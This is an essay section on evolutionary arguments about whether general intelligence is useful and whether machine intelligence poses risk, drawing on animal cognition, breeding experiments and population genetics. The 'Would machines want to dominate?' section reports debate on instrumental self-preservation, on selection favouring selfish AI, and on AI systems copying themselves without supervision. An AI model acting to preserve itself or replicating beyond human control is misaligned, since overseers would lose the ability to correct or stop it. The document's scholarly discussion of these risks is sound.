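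If Hoel is right about animals, this explains premise 4 quite well, since an animal has to succeed only in the niche it occupies. But the explanation covers less than he wants. One reader replied that humans outdo lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that we may be a long way from the point where any gain in one ability means a loss in another. A generalist also needn't be best at everything to be dangerous. Hoel has since partly changed his position. In a later note, he expects to see general AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

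### A ceiling on evolved minds

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, published in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Miles (2024) defends a version of the difficulty reading. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted eight major transitions in the history of life. One was the move from asexual to sexual reproduction, and the last was high intelligence through language.

Miles argues that evolution meets two ceilings. Below the lower one, intelligence hinders its own growth. Smarter primates are better at cheating one another, and small groups limit the opportunities to cheat, so baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while the smarter chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. But advanced language and learning across generations need very large, cooperative groups. He says only one species in more than a billion has got past this obstacle.

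The difficulty reading needs an account like this, which explains how a trait could be very valuable once complete even though increases along the way bring no benefit. On this account, a little more intelligence is of limited use to a chimpanzee, so the two readings can both be true at different levels.

The ceiling is harder to believe. Miles thinks natural selection stops once culture holds groups together, so no evolved being anywhere could become much smarter than we are. He expects aliens to have an average IQ of about 100. But selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children survive, and living in a nation doesn't remove those differences. Even if he were right, the ceiling would apply only to minds that natural selection produces. Engineers can select for intelligence whether or not it leads to more descendants.

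### Kruel's argument from what evolution achieved

Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* also appeals to evolution. Its argument is based on what evolution did produce and does not rely on rarity, whereas Mayr reasons from what evolution mostly failed to produce.

He accepts that the design evolution produced for general intelligence was probably just the first that worked, so better ones should exist. But he points out that evolution, though blind, also produced altruism, which has benefits at a level far above the individual. He thinks human designers have yet to show comparable ingenuity, and concludes that intelligence "isn't many levels above evolution".

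Kruel's other example compares aircraft with birds. He grants that a large cargo version of the Boeing 747 can take off at almost double its empty weight, whereas a harpy eagle lifts about three quarters of its own. But the eagle can snatch its cargo from a mountainside. A commenter objected that we can learn little about design from such ratios, because small things are relatively stronger than big ones. Doubling an animal's length multiplies its weight by about eight but the cross-section of its muscles by only about four.

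Altruism is a less impressive feat of design than it sounds. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. Selection is good at problems like this, which it can solve in small steps. The comparison also leaves out time. If a slow process and a fast one produce equally good designs, the fast one is a much better designer, and speed could decide a contest between a machine and its makers.

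Kruel asks whether deliberate research beats blind discovery by enough to make an intelligence explosion likely, and he doubts that the evidence justifies giving one even a 1 per cent probability. He suspects that real novelty depends on luck for people as much as for evolution, and that big improvements in intelligence would need a lot of it.

Kruel's argument is hard to combine with the difficulty reading, on which general intelligence is rare because evolution had trouble producing it. The two support each other on the date, since if engineers are hardly better than evolution, what was hard for evolution should be hard for them as well. But Kruel's argument relies on evolution being a good designer, and the better it is, the harder it becomes to blame its lack of skill for the rarity of general intelligence. A critic who combines the two is pushed towards saying that general intelligence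 is rare because it seldom gave organisms a net advantage.

### How much rarity should change our minds

We can use numbers to see what rarity does and doesn't support. Suppose we start with three equally likely hypotheses about general intelligence. The chances in the middle column are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of seeing it so rarely | Probability after |
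|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to evolve | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| Useful but hard to evolve | 33% | 90% | 49% |
| Not useful | 33% | 90% | 49% |

We get the last column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of rarity under that hypothesis, then scaling the results to add up to one. The probability of "useful and easy" falls almost to zero. But the probability that general intelligence is useful, which combines the top two rows, falls only from 67 to 51 per cent. Rarity is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so it doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other.

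How much rarity lowers the probability of "useful" depends on why we believed it. Suppose we still give it two thirds, with half of our total probability on "useful and easy" and a sixth on "useful but hard". Rarity then lowers it to 37 per cent. If we swap those two figures, it falls only to 60 per cent. Rarity should therefore trouble someone who expected evolution to find general intelligence quickly much more than someone who expected it to be hard.

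The 90 per cent figure for "not useful" is generous. If general intelligence were no use to any animal, we would expect it never to have evolved, although we could only find ourselves in a world where it had. The hypothesis has to mean that general intelligence is useful only in unusual circumstances. Critics then have to say what those circumstances are and show that machines won't be in them.

### Evidence that could separate the two

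To choose between "useful but hard" and "not useful", we need observations that one predicts better than the other, such as the results of breeding experiments. The New York Times (2008) described how the biologist Tadeusz Kawecki and his colleagues bred fruit flies for learning. They offered flies orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They changed which jelly was bitter between generations, so inheriting a taste for one flavour would not help.

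After 15 generations, the flies learned in less than an hour what had taken their ancestors many hours. But their larvae did worse when the researchers mixed them with larvae of another strain and gave them little food. So selection could easily produce better learning, and wild flies probably lack it because the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. That favours the usefulness reading, but only for a small improvement in flies. General intelligence requires much more than remembering a bitter jelly, and there could still be a serious obstacle at higher levels of intelligence.

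The fossil record could help distinguish these two explanations. If intelligence is useful but hard to evolve fully, we would expect many lineages to grow more intelligent and then stall at a similar level. If it seldom brings a net benefit, most lineages should never start to grow more intelligent, and those that do should often lose what they gained. Sagan thought he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossils, which would favour the first explanation if the trend is real.

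The history of the one species that evolved general intelligence is also evidence. Suppose that history is ten times as likely if general intelligence is useful as if it isn't. In the example above, this would raise the probability of "useful" from 51 to 91 per cent, but the probability of "useful and easy" would still be only 5 per cent. So even strong evidence that intelligence is useful would do little to show that it is easy to produce.

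### Would machines want to dominate?

Another argument based on natural selection concerns what machines would want, and people sometimes mistake it for this objection. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself. Animals want to survive because selection built that instinct into their nervous systems, and in our violent primate ancestors intelligence became linked to social dominance. Machines have not undergone natural selection, so they have no such drives unless we supply them.

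Zador and LeCun point to elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence can't be what makes the males fight.

Zador and LeCun do not hold the usefulness reading. They call intelligence "a powerful adaptation" and compare it with horns, claws and flight. Their argument doesn't refute the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not rely on a survival instinct. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reasoning for the thesis: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The article says this reasoning rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. It also says it is strange that people neglect Darwinian selection,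 which we know can produce selfish creatures in any medium, including software.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich take up that possibility in *The Selfish Machine*. They respond to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argues that AI systems will vary, that companies will copy some more than others, and that selection will therefore favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems get a successor.

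Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. An army could select its systems for lethality, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and the danger would be grave. Boudry and Friederich also credit human dominance over other species to our intelligence, especially our collective intelligence, which is close to the opposite of the usefulness reading.

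Miles draws a gloomier conclusion about motives from the same theory. He thinks compassion appeared only with the transition to high intelligence, and that machines developed by imitating biology are a billion times more likely to lack it than to have it. The number is baseless, because the share of species that are compassionate isn't the probability that an engineered system will be. But his worry is compatible with Zador and LeCun's reassurance, because a machine could lack both compassion and any urge to dominate. The paperclip maximiser in the risk arguments is an example.

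## How late and how rare general intelligence is, and why

Critics who appeal to evolution assume that general intelligence appeared late and only once. How late it appeared depends on when we start counting, and whether it appeared once or several times depends on which abilities we count as general intelligence.

### The dates

Biologists date early events in the history of life in two main ways. They can look for fossils or chemical traces in rocks of known age. They can also use a molecular clock, which estimates how long ago two lineages split by counting the differences between their genes. Dated fossils are used to set the clock's rate. The clock usually gives the earlier date, because a group has to exist for a while before it leaves a fossil that somebody finds.

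The familiar figure of 3.8 billion years for the age of life comes from the earliest claimed traces in rocks. In *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, Westall (2025) reports that molecular clocks give an earlier date for the last common ancestor of all living things, between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago. Westall also warns that non-biological processes can affect some of the early chemical evidence.

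The table shows how much of life's history had passed before each event, if we start counting 4.2 billion years ago.

| Event | Approximate date | Share of life's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all complex cells | 1.80–1.67 billion years ago | 59% |
| First animals | 800–590 million years ago | 81–86% |
| Last common ancestor of birds and mammals | 320 million years ago | 92% |
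| Toothed whales with enlarged brains | 35 million years ago | 99.2% |
| Split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees | 7 million years ago, give or take a few million | 99.8% |
| First stone tools | 3 million years ago | 99.9% |
| Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 years ago | 99.99% |

Complex cells, which make up all animals, plants and fungi, have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, the compartments that release energy from food. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated duplications in 135 gene families and concluded that such cells took more than a billion years to evolve. On their account, the host cell already had a nucleus and an internal skeleton when it acquired mitochondria about 2.2 billion years ago. *Eukaryogenesis* accepts that they may be right but objects that they infer a great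 deal from one type of analysis.

Researchers also disagree about when the first animals appeared. The oldest undisputed animal fossils are about 574 million years old. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, place the origin of animals not long before that, and *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* gives their average estimate as 613 to 593 million years ago. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, favour 800 to 700 million years ago.

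Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose the earliest date they allow. They look for rocks that should have preserved animals, had there been any, but contain none. Some use fossil beds in China that are about 600 million years old. Lole Durbin and colleagues tested this reasoning on similar beds in Mongolia. Those beds also contain no definite animals, but they formed 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The lack of animals in the Chinese beds is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Using older rocks as the limit moves the estimates back to between about 746 and 791 million years ago, with margins of 27 to 54 million years.

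This dispute makes little difference to the objection. On any of these dates, more than four fifths of life's history had passed before the first animals appeared. A bacterium can't evolve slightly better reasoning, so we can learn little about whether reasoning is an advantage from the billions of years when all life was single-celled. A fairer measure is the 600 to 800 million years or so that natural selection has had to work on nervous systems. General intelligence is late even by this measure, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for only the last 0.05 per cent of that time.

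It developed gradually, though. Early members of the human lineage had brains of about 400 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's, and ours average about 1,350. Most of the increase happened in the last two or three million years. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains as large as ours, controlled fire and made elaborate stone tools. Human-level intelligence arose in one lineage, but it may not have been limited to one species.

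### Clever animals

In 2002, Alex Weir and colleagues at Oxford gave a New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight piece of wire and a tube with a small bucket of food at the bottom. She bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out, and repeated this in nine of ten valid trials. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs, so she may have been adapting a natural habit instead of inventing a technique.

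Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide both worms and peanuts. Jays prefer worms, but these birds had learned that worms rot. Four hours after hiding the food, they searched where they had put the worms, but after five days they went for the peanuts. They must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

Parrots evolved their large brains separately from crows. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot called Alex to name colours, shapes and materials, and he could say which of these properties two objects had in common. Louis Herman taught dolphins commands in which order mattered, and they could distinguish an instruction to take the hoop to the ball from one to take the ball to the hoop.

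Joshua Plotnik and colleagues tested whether elephants understand that they need a partner. Two elephants could pull in a table of food only if each took one end of the same rope. If one pulled alone, the rope slipped out. Elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive before pulling.

Octopuses are the most distant case. Divers in Indonesia have filmed them carrying halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later hiding inside them. Carrying the shells slows an octopus down and doesn't protect it, so it benefits only when it hides in them.

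Most of these experiments involved a handful of animals, often raised by people. The tests are also hard to interpret. Chimpanzees, dolphins, magpies and at least one elephant have recognised a mark on their own bodies in a mirror, which many researchers took as a sign of advanced self-awareness. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has also passed this test, so either the fish is more intelligent than people assumed or the test is easier.

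*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a talk by Carl Shulman for the institute that later became MIRI, lists chimpanzees, dolphins, crows and octopuses as cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. The last common ancestor of crows and chimpanzees lived about 320 million years ago and had a small brain. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was something like a flatworm. Birds also evolved a different brain design, with neurons packed so tightly that a macaw has more of them in its forebrain than a macaque, whose brain is several times heavier.

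### What only humans do

Humans differ from these animals most clearly in how they build on what others have learned. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, point out that many animals learn from one another. One review of feeding habits alone found 97 examples, in animals as different as baboons, lizards and fish. A young rat comes to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. But it could discover that food without help, and other rats only make the discovery more likely.

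Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Boyd and Richerson give the example of the !Kung San, who survive in the Kalahari because they know which plants are edible in each season, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but rely on entirely different knowledge in the Arctic. In 1996, the only well-documented cases outside humans were the song dialects of birds and possibly some chimpanzee behaviour.

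In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues directly compared capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and nursery-school children using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours, and none of the capuchins had after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and sometimes shared their rewards.

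Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited mental abilities. A weaverbird's nest, for example, is at least as intricate as a simple hut. But natural selection took a very long time to produce the weaverbird's skill, while people can develop a new kind of shelter through culture in a few generations.

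### Once or many times?

People who agree about all these animals can still disagree about how often intelligence evolved, because they define it differently. If it means learning from experience, almost every animal with a nervous system has it. If it means solving unfamiliar problems flexibly, it evolved at least half a dozen times. If it means learning from others well enough to accumulate knowledge, there is one clear case and a few partial ones. Only one lineage meets Mayr's test, which was building a civilisation.

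A critic could draw the line for general intelligence at any of these points, but has to keep it there throughout the argument. If crows and octopuses count, general intelligence isn't rare and the objection fails. If it requires civilisation, it is rare, but then crows and elephants aren't failures to evolve intelligence, since they show that selection often favours a good deal of it and then stops favouring more.

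Shulman argues that getting from simple nervous systems to the intelligence of a crow or octopus can't have been very unlikely, since several lineages did it. Getting from there to human intelligence might still have been. He also suggests that the unlikely step may have come much earlier. All these animals inherited their neurons from the same remote ancestor, and perhaps that ancestor happened to have a nervous system that scales up unusually well. In that case, the lineages' successes would be less independent than they look.

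### What a brain costs

People who think intelligence is powerful first reply that a useful trait can be rare if it needs a lot of energy or is hard to evolve. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and a young child's brain uses a far larger share. An animal with a large brain has to find extra food or save energy elsewhere.

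In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that our ancestors offset the energy used by a larger brain by using less on digestion, an idea known as the expensive-tissue hypothesis. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and ours is much smaller than expected for a primate of our size. A small gut suits an animal that eats meat or other rich food, but a cow couldn't make the same saving, because it needs a large gut to live on grass.

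Brains also take time to grow and learn. If animals of a species have a 20 per cent chance of dying each year, only about one in nine will live to the age of ten, so natural selection is unlikely to favour a brain that becomes useful only at that age. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, 60 per cent will live that long. This helps to explain why clever animals such as apes, elephants, parrots and dolphins live for decades.

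Even an animal that already has the brain for learning does badly while it learns, whereas an instinct works the first time. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower properly, and young birds often go hungry while they learn to find food. *Nematode mind* explains that learning tends to be worthwhile where conditions vary within a single lifetime but remain fairly predictable. If nothing changes, an instinct does the same job without the practice, and if everything changes at random, there is nothing useful to learn.

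How much an animal gains from intelligence also depends on its body and way of life. A dolphin has no hands for making tools and can't make a fire underwater. Crows can make tools, but a flying animal can't carry a heavy head. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms, but most live only a year or two, and the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young can't learn from her. Our ancestors already had hands, long lives and close social groups. Each is fairly common among primates, but few other animals have all three.

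### Breeding larger brains

We can measure some of these costs by selecting for intelligence and seeing what else changes. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues did so with guppies, small tropical fish that reproduce quickly. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the procedure. The researchers started three separate populations of 75 pairs each. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed at least twice first. They then measured the parents' brain weight relative to body length and bred from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters. In later generations, they used the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction. This produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

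After only two generations, the brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent bigger. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the difference had reached 15.4 per cent, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9 per cent.

Females with larger brains did better in a test where they had to tell two symbols from four to get food. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts (about 20 per cent smaller in males and 8 per cent in females) and produced about 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* adds that large-brained females grew more slowly when young. They didn't make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better.

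Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the experiment showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), and later results partly support it. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when the rewarded choice kept switching between two options, brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

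A larger brain can also help female guppies survive predators. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put large-brained and small-brained guppies into six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies. Over five months, large-brained females had 13.5 per cent higher survival than small-brained ones. Brain size made no noticeable difference to male survival.

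On a rough calculation, a female that is 13.5 per cent more likely to survive but has 19 per cent fewer young leaves about 8 per cent fewer descendants, since 1.135 × 0.81 is about 0.92. She would need a survival advantage of about 23 per cent to break even. The exact figures mean little, because the calculation treats one brood and five months as a lifetime. But it shows how the same brain could be worth its energy in a stream full of predators and not in a safe one.

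### Breeding better learners

Kawecki's fruit flies, bred to remember which jelly was bitter, became at least somewhat better at learning in general. In at least one set of populations, the improvement carried over to a task with different stimuli, a different behaviour and a different kind of punishment. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) compared several selected populations with several controls. The selected larvae were consistently worse at competing for food, so the weakness wasn't an accident in one population.

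The flies bred for learning also died about 15 per cent sooner. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, tested the same trade-off in flies bred for long life, and found that these learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fly populations also evolved worse learning as they adapted to poor food.

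Results in other animals are less consistent. *What are the costs of learning?* found that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary ones. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the populations gradually lost the ability once selection stopped. *The quick are the dead* reports that wild pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer than quick ones. It also mentions an experiment in which male worms bred for better learning died sooner but fathered more offspring.

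Species differ a great deal in how much they give up to learn better, and it isn't always clear what they give up. *Nematode mind* cautions that two traits can vary in opposite directions without competing for the same limited energy. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello hesitated to extend the guppy finding to other species and wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

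The guppies support the usefulness reading in the same limited way as the flies. A guppy with a 15 per cent bigger brain is still far less intelligent than an ape, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment on animals near the level of apes.

### Why learning from others may not pay at first

Boyd and Richerson offer a different explanation for why cumulative culture is rare. They argue that the ability to copy others is very useful when everyone has it but of little use when hardly anyone does. If nobody around you knows more than you could find out for yourself, the ability to learn from them isn't worth the resources it uses.

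This argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of social learning. Suppose an early human relative discovers how to make sharp flakes by striking stones together. In the first kind, its companions spend time near the same stones, and some of them work out the technique for themselves. The habit can survive in the group this way, but if a talented individual finds a better way to strike the stones, the improvement is lost when that individual dies, because every learner starts from scratch. In the second, companions learn a new action by watching it, so they can start from the improved version and add to it.

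Boyd and Richerson think this second kind of learning requires special mental machinery, and that being intelligent and living in groups are not enough. Capuchin monkeys live in groups, use tools and can learn very demanding tasks in captivity, but laboratory tests suggest that they don't learn by imitation.

In the simpler of Boyd and Richerson's two mathematical models, each animal has a probability δ of working out a useful skill alone. Having the skill adds D to its fitness, which we can think of as its number of surviving offspring. In each generation, there is a probability γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. Some animals can copy. They watch *n* random members of the previous generation, acquire the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise try to work it out alone. Learning alone costs C<sub>I</sub>, copying costs C<sub>S</sub>, and the capacity to copy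 costs K whether or not the animal gets to use it. When copiers are rare, their numbers grow only if

$$\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^n\bigr)\,(1-\gamma)\,\bigl[D(1-\delta)+C_I-C_S\bigr] > K$$

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the animals watched has the skill. The second is the chance that the skill still works. The part in square brackets is how much better it is to copy the skill than to try to discover it.

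If everyone is a copier and each copier watches only one animal, we divide the left side by γ + (1 − γ)δ. This divisor is small when discoveries and environmental changes are both rare, so the benefit of copying becomes much larger.

Suppose that one animal in twenty discovers the skill alone, and that the environment changes once in a hundred generations on average. The skill brings 10 per cent more offspring, and copying takes as much effort as learning alone. If only one animal can copy, and it watches one other animal, it has a 5 per cent chance of watching one with the skill. The ability to copy therefore raises its number of offspring by about 0.5 per cent. If the extra brain tissue reduces that number by 2 per cent, selection removes the ability.

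In a population of copiers, the skill accumulates instead. Five per cent have it in the first generation, about half after 14 generations and 90 per cent after 45, unless the environment changes in the meantime. Averaged over such changes, a copier watches a skilled animal 84 per cent of the time and gains 7.9 per cent, well above the 2 per cent it loses by having the ability to copy. With these numbers, that ability becomes a net benefit only when about 81 per cent of the population already has it. Boyd and Richerson call the range below that level an "adaptive valley", because selection would have to carry a population through it while the ability does harm.

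Their second model allows gradual improvement, so a population can end up with behaviour no individual could have invented. The result is similar. At first, copying is worth only what one animal can learn in one lifetime, but once copying is common, it is worth a large part of what many generations have learned.

The valley is deeper for difficult skills, so the argument is strongest for them. If a copier in the example watches ten animals instead of one, it has a 40 per cent chance of seeing the skill even when copiers are rare. This raises its gain to 3.8 per cent and removes the valley. But if only one animal in a thousand can discover the skill, the gain from watching ten others is just 0.1 per cent.

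The assumption that animals copy others at random also makes the valley harder to cross. Young animals spend most of their time with their mothers and siblings, who often carry the same genes, so a family of copiers could accumulate skills even if copiers were rare in the population.

Boyd and Richerson think our ancestors may have crossed the barrier by accident. Understanding what someone is trying to do makes it easier to imitate them. This ability could have evolved because it helped animals predict what others in their group would do next, and only later have become useful for imitation. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) suggests that many animals became better learners during the ice ages, but only the human lineage got past the barrier.

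Two later experiments, however, found that animals could learn from others what they had not worked out alone. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues described a box that bumblebees could open only by pushing one tab aside and then another. Bees on their own never managed it, even over 24 days. The researchers trained a few by rewarding the first step as well, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that extra reward. In the same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result with chimpanzees in Zambia. For three months, none of 66 chimpanzees worked out how to get peanuts from a machine. After the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it.

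So animals without cumulative culture can sometimes learn things from others that they can't discover alone. This weakens Boyd and Richerson's claim that such animals lack the capacity to do so. The results still fit their broader point, because humans had to supply the skill in both experiments. Even if wild bees had the capacity, they might have little to learn with it. Most bumblebees also die before winter, and the young queens that survive start new colonies alone, so a discovery is easily lost.

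### How much the reply concedes

If intelligence is rare because it has large drawbacks, then critics are right about most animals. More intelligence would help many of them find food or avoid predators, but the drawbacks would reduce their offspring by at least as much as these benefits increased them. So defenders have to give up the premise that many kinds of animal would reproduce better with more intelligence.

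Those who define intelligence as optimisation power can keep the premise that intelligence helps in reaching goals. The breeding experiments concern the trade-offs that guppies and flies face, and another kind of system may face different ones.

The claim that general intelligence is rare because its disadvantages usually outweigh its benefits is a dangerously easy explanation, because we can say the same of any trait that an animal lacks. Nobody has measured how a little more intelligence would affect a wild chimpanzee's survival or fertility. For animals near our own level, we mostly infer that the disadvantages are too great from the fact that these animals didn't evolve more intelligence. If defenders of intelligence as optimisation power use those disadvantages to explain its rarity, they can't also use the rarity as evidence that the disadvantages exist.

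Boyd and Richerson's argument instead supports the difficulty reading, at least for the step from apes to humans, because on their account the ability's benefits would far outweigh its drawbacks if enough animals had it. Their argument also implies that much of what makes humans capable comes from populations and their accumulated knowledge, rather than from individual brains alone. How large the benefit was once the ability had become common enough among our ancestors is a separate question.

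### Which costs machines escape

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that most of the limits on human intelligence come from our biology. A larger head might not fit through the birth canal of an animal that walks upright. Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but ours are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. A larger brain needs longer connections, which are slow and use more energy. We also evolved to get on with each other, and in a group it is sometimes easier to be likeable and rely on someone else's intelligence.

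The post also questions Hoel's suggestion that being good at one kind of thinking must make us worse at another. Among most people, those who are better at one mental task tend to be better at others too. If memory, attention and reasoning drew on a fixed supply of resources, we would expect the opposite. This is a reasonable point about people, but they all have much the same kind of brain, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when someone builds a very different one.

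Machines escape some of these limits. A data centre doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, reproduce or run from predators, and it can draw more power than any animal could get from food. But it still has to get rid of heat, and signals still take time to cross it, both on a larger scale than in a brain.

Machines also use a lot of energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours, on chips that each draw up to 700 watts. At full power, the chips alone would use about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as six thousand brains use in their first twenty years.

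The model also needed far more data. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to read them all. Needing this much text is a practical limit, because people have written only a finite amount.

Training is the equivalent of a long childhood, except that a trained model can be copied in minutes. Each young chimpanzee has to start again, because a chimpanzee's experience is lost when it dies. Spread over ten million users, the 21.6 million kilowatt-hours used in training come to about 2 each, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. Running the copies takes additional energy, but the training doesn't have to be repeated.

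Language models also did not have to cross Boyd and Richerson's valley. The first animal able to learn complicated things from others had nobody to learn them from, whereas the first language models had a large part of everything people had written. This advantage depends on human culture, and it isn't evidence of how well machines would add to that knowledge themselves.

The post concedes that the physical world could hold a machine back. Getting raw materials and working with them takes time, however fast the machine thinks.

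Machines also have niches in which intelligence isn't worth the expense. A thermostat keeps a room warm with a few cheap parts, and connecting it to a language model would use more electricity for little benefit. But while an animal has to maintain its whole brain even when it has no use for it, a company can run a capable model only for the tasks that justify the expense and use simpler devices for the rest.

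## What the rise of humans shows about the payoff of intelligence

Defenders of the risk arguments first reply that brains use a lot of energy and take years to become useful. More boldly, they also argue that the rarity of general intelligence supports their side. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that it would be surprising for humans to be so far ahead of all other species if each gain in cognition had been much harder to get than the last. If natural selection didn't meet sharply falling returns on the way to human intelligence, a machine that improves itself might not meet them either.

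### One species far ahead

If cognitive ability grew only as the base-ten logarithm of the selection for it, a lineage that had undergone ten times as much selection as another would be only one level ahead. The leader's progress would keep slowing, and species with a much shorter history of selection for intelligence would be close behind.

Yudkowsky's example is language. If returns on intelligence fell sharply, full grammar should have been much harder to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler system of words with little grammar. Chimpanzees should then have had time to reach protolanguage while our ancestors were still evolving grammar, but they never did. He contrasts language with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has displaced the others by having a much better poison.

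This reasoning assumes that the other species were also under selection for intelligence. If a little more intelligence brings a chimpanzee no extra offspring, chimpanzees won't evolve grammar, however easy the next step is. No other living animal has anything like an elephant's trunk, but since other animals weren't evolving trunks, we don't conclude that trunks get easier to improve as they get longer.

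Some species also nearly caught up. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and several kinds of human were still alive 100,000 years ago. All but ours have since died out, perhaps partly because of us. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so empty today partly because the species that filled it are extinct.

### How fast a helpful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky supports his argument with two standard results from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers an average of 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every 1 that other members of the population have. In a population of *N* individuals, its prospects of fixation, which means spreading until everyone carries it, are roughly

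$$\text{chance of fixation} \approx 2s \qquad\qquad \text{time to fixation} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}\ \text{generations}$$

The chance is low because the mutation starts in a single individual. Even with a 3 per cent advantage, that individual has about a 36 per cent chance of passing on no copies. Let *p* be the chance that the mutation escapes extinction. The mutation dies out only if every copy passed on dies out, which gives 1 − *p* = e<sup>−(1+*s*)*p*</sup>. When *s* is small, *p* is close to 2*s*.

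The formula for time adds two stages. The number of copies of the mutation grows by a fraction *s* each generation, so the mutation takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to become common. Removing the last of the old variant takes about as long again.

Yudkowsky's example is a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. The table adds smaller advantages and assumes 25 years per generation.

| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of fixation | Generations | Years |
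|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 262,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation in the bottom row would have only one chance in 5,000 of spreading, and spreading would take nearly all the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the one before, the advantages would soon have become too small for selection to act on, and progress would have stalled. But human brains changed a great deal in a few million years, so Yudkowsky concludes that the advantage from each new mutation can't have fallen very far.

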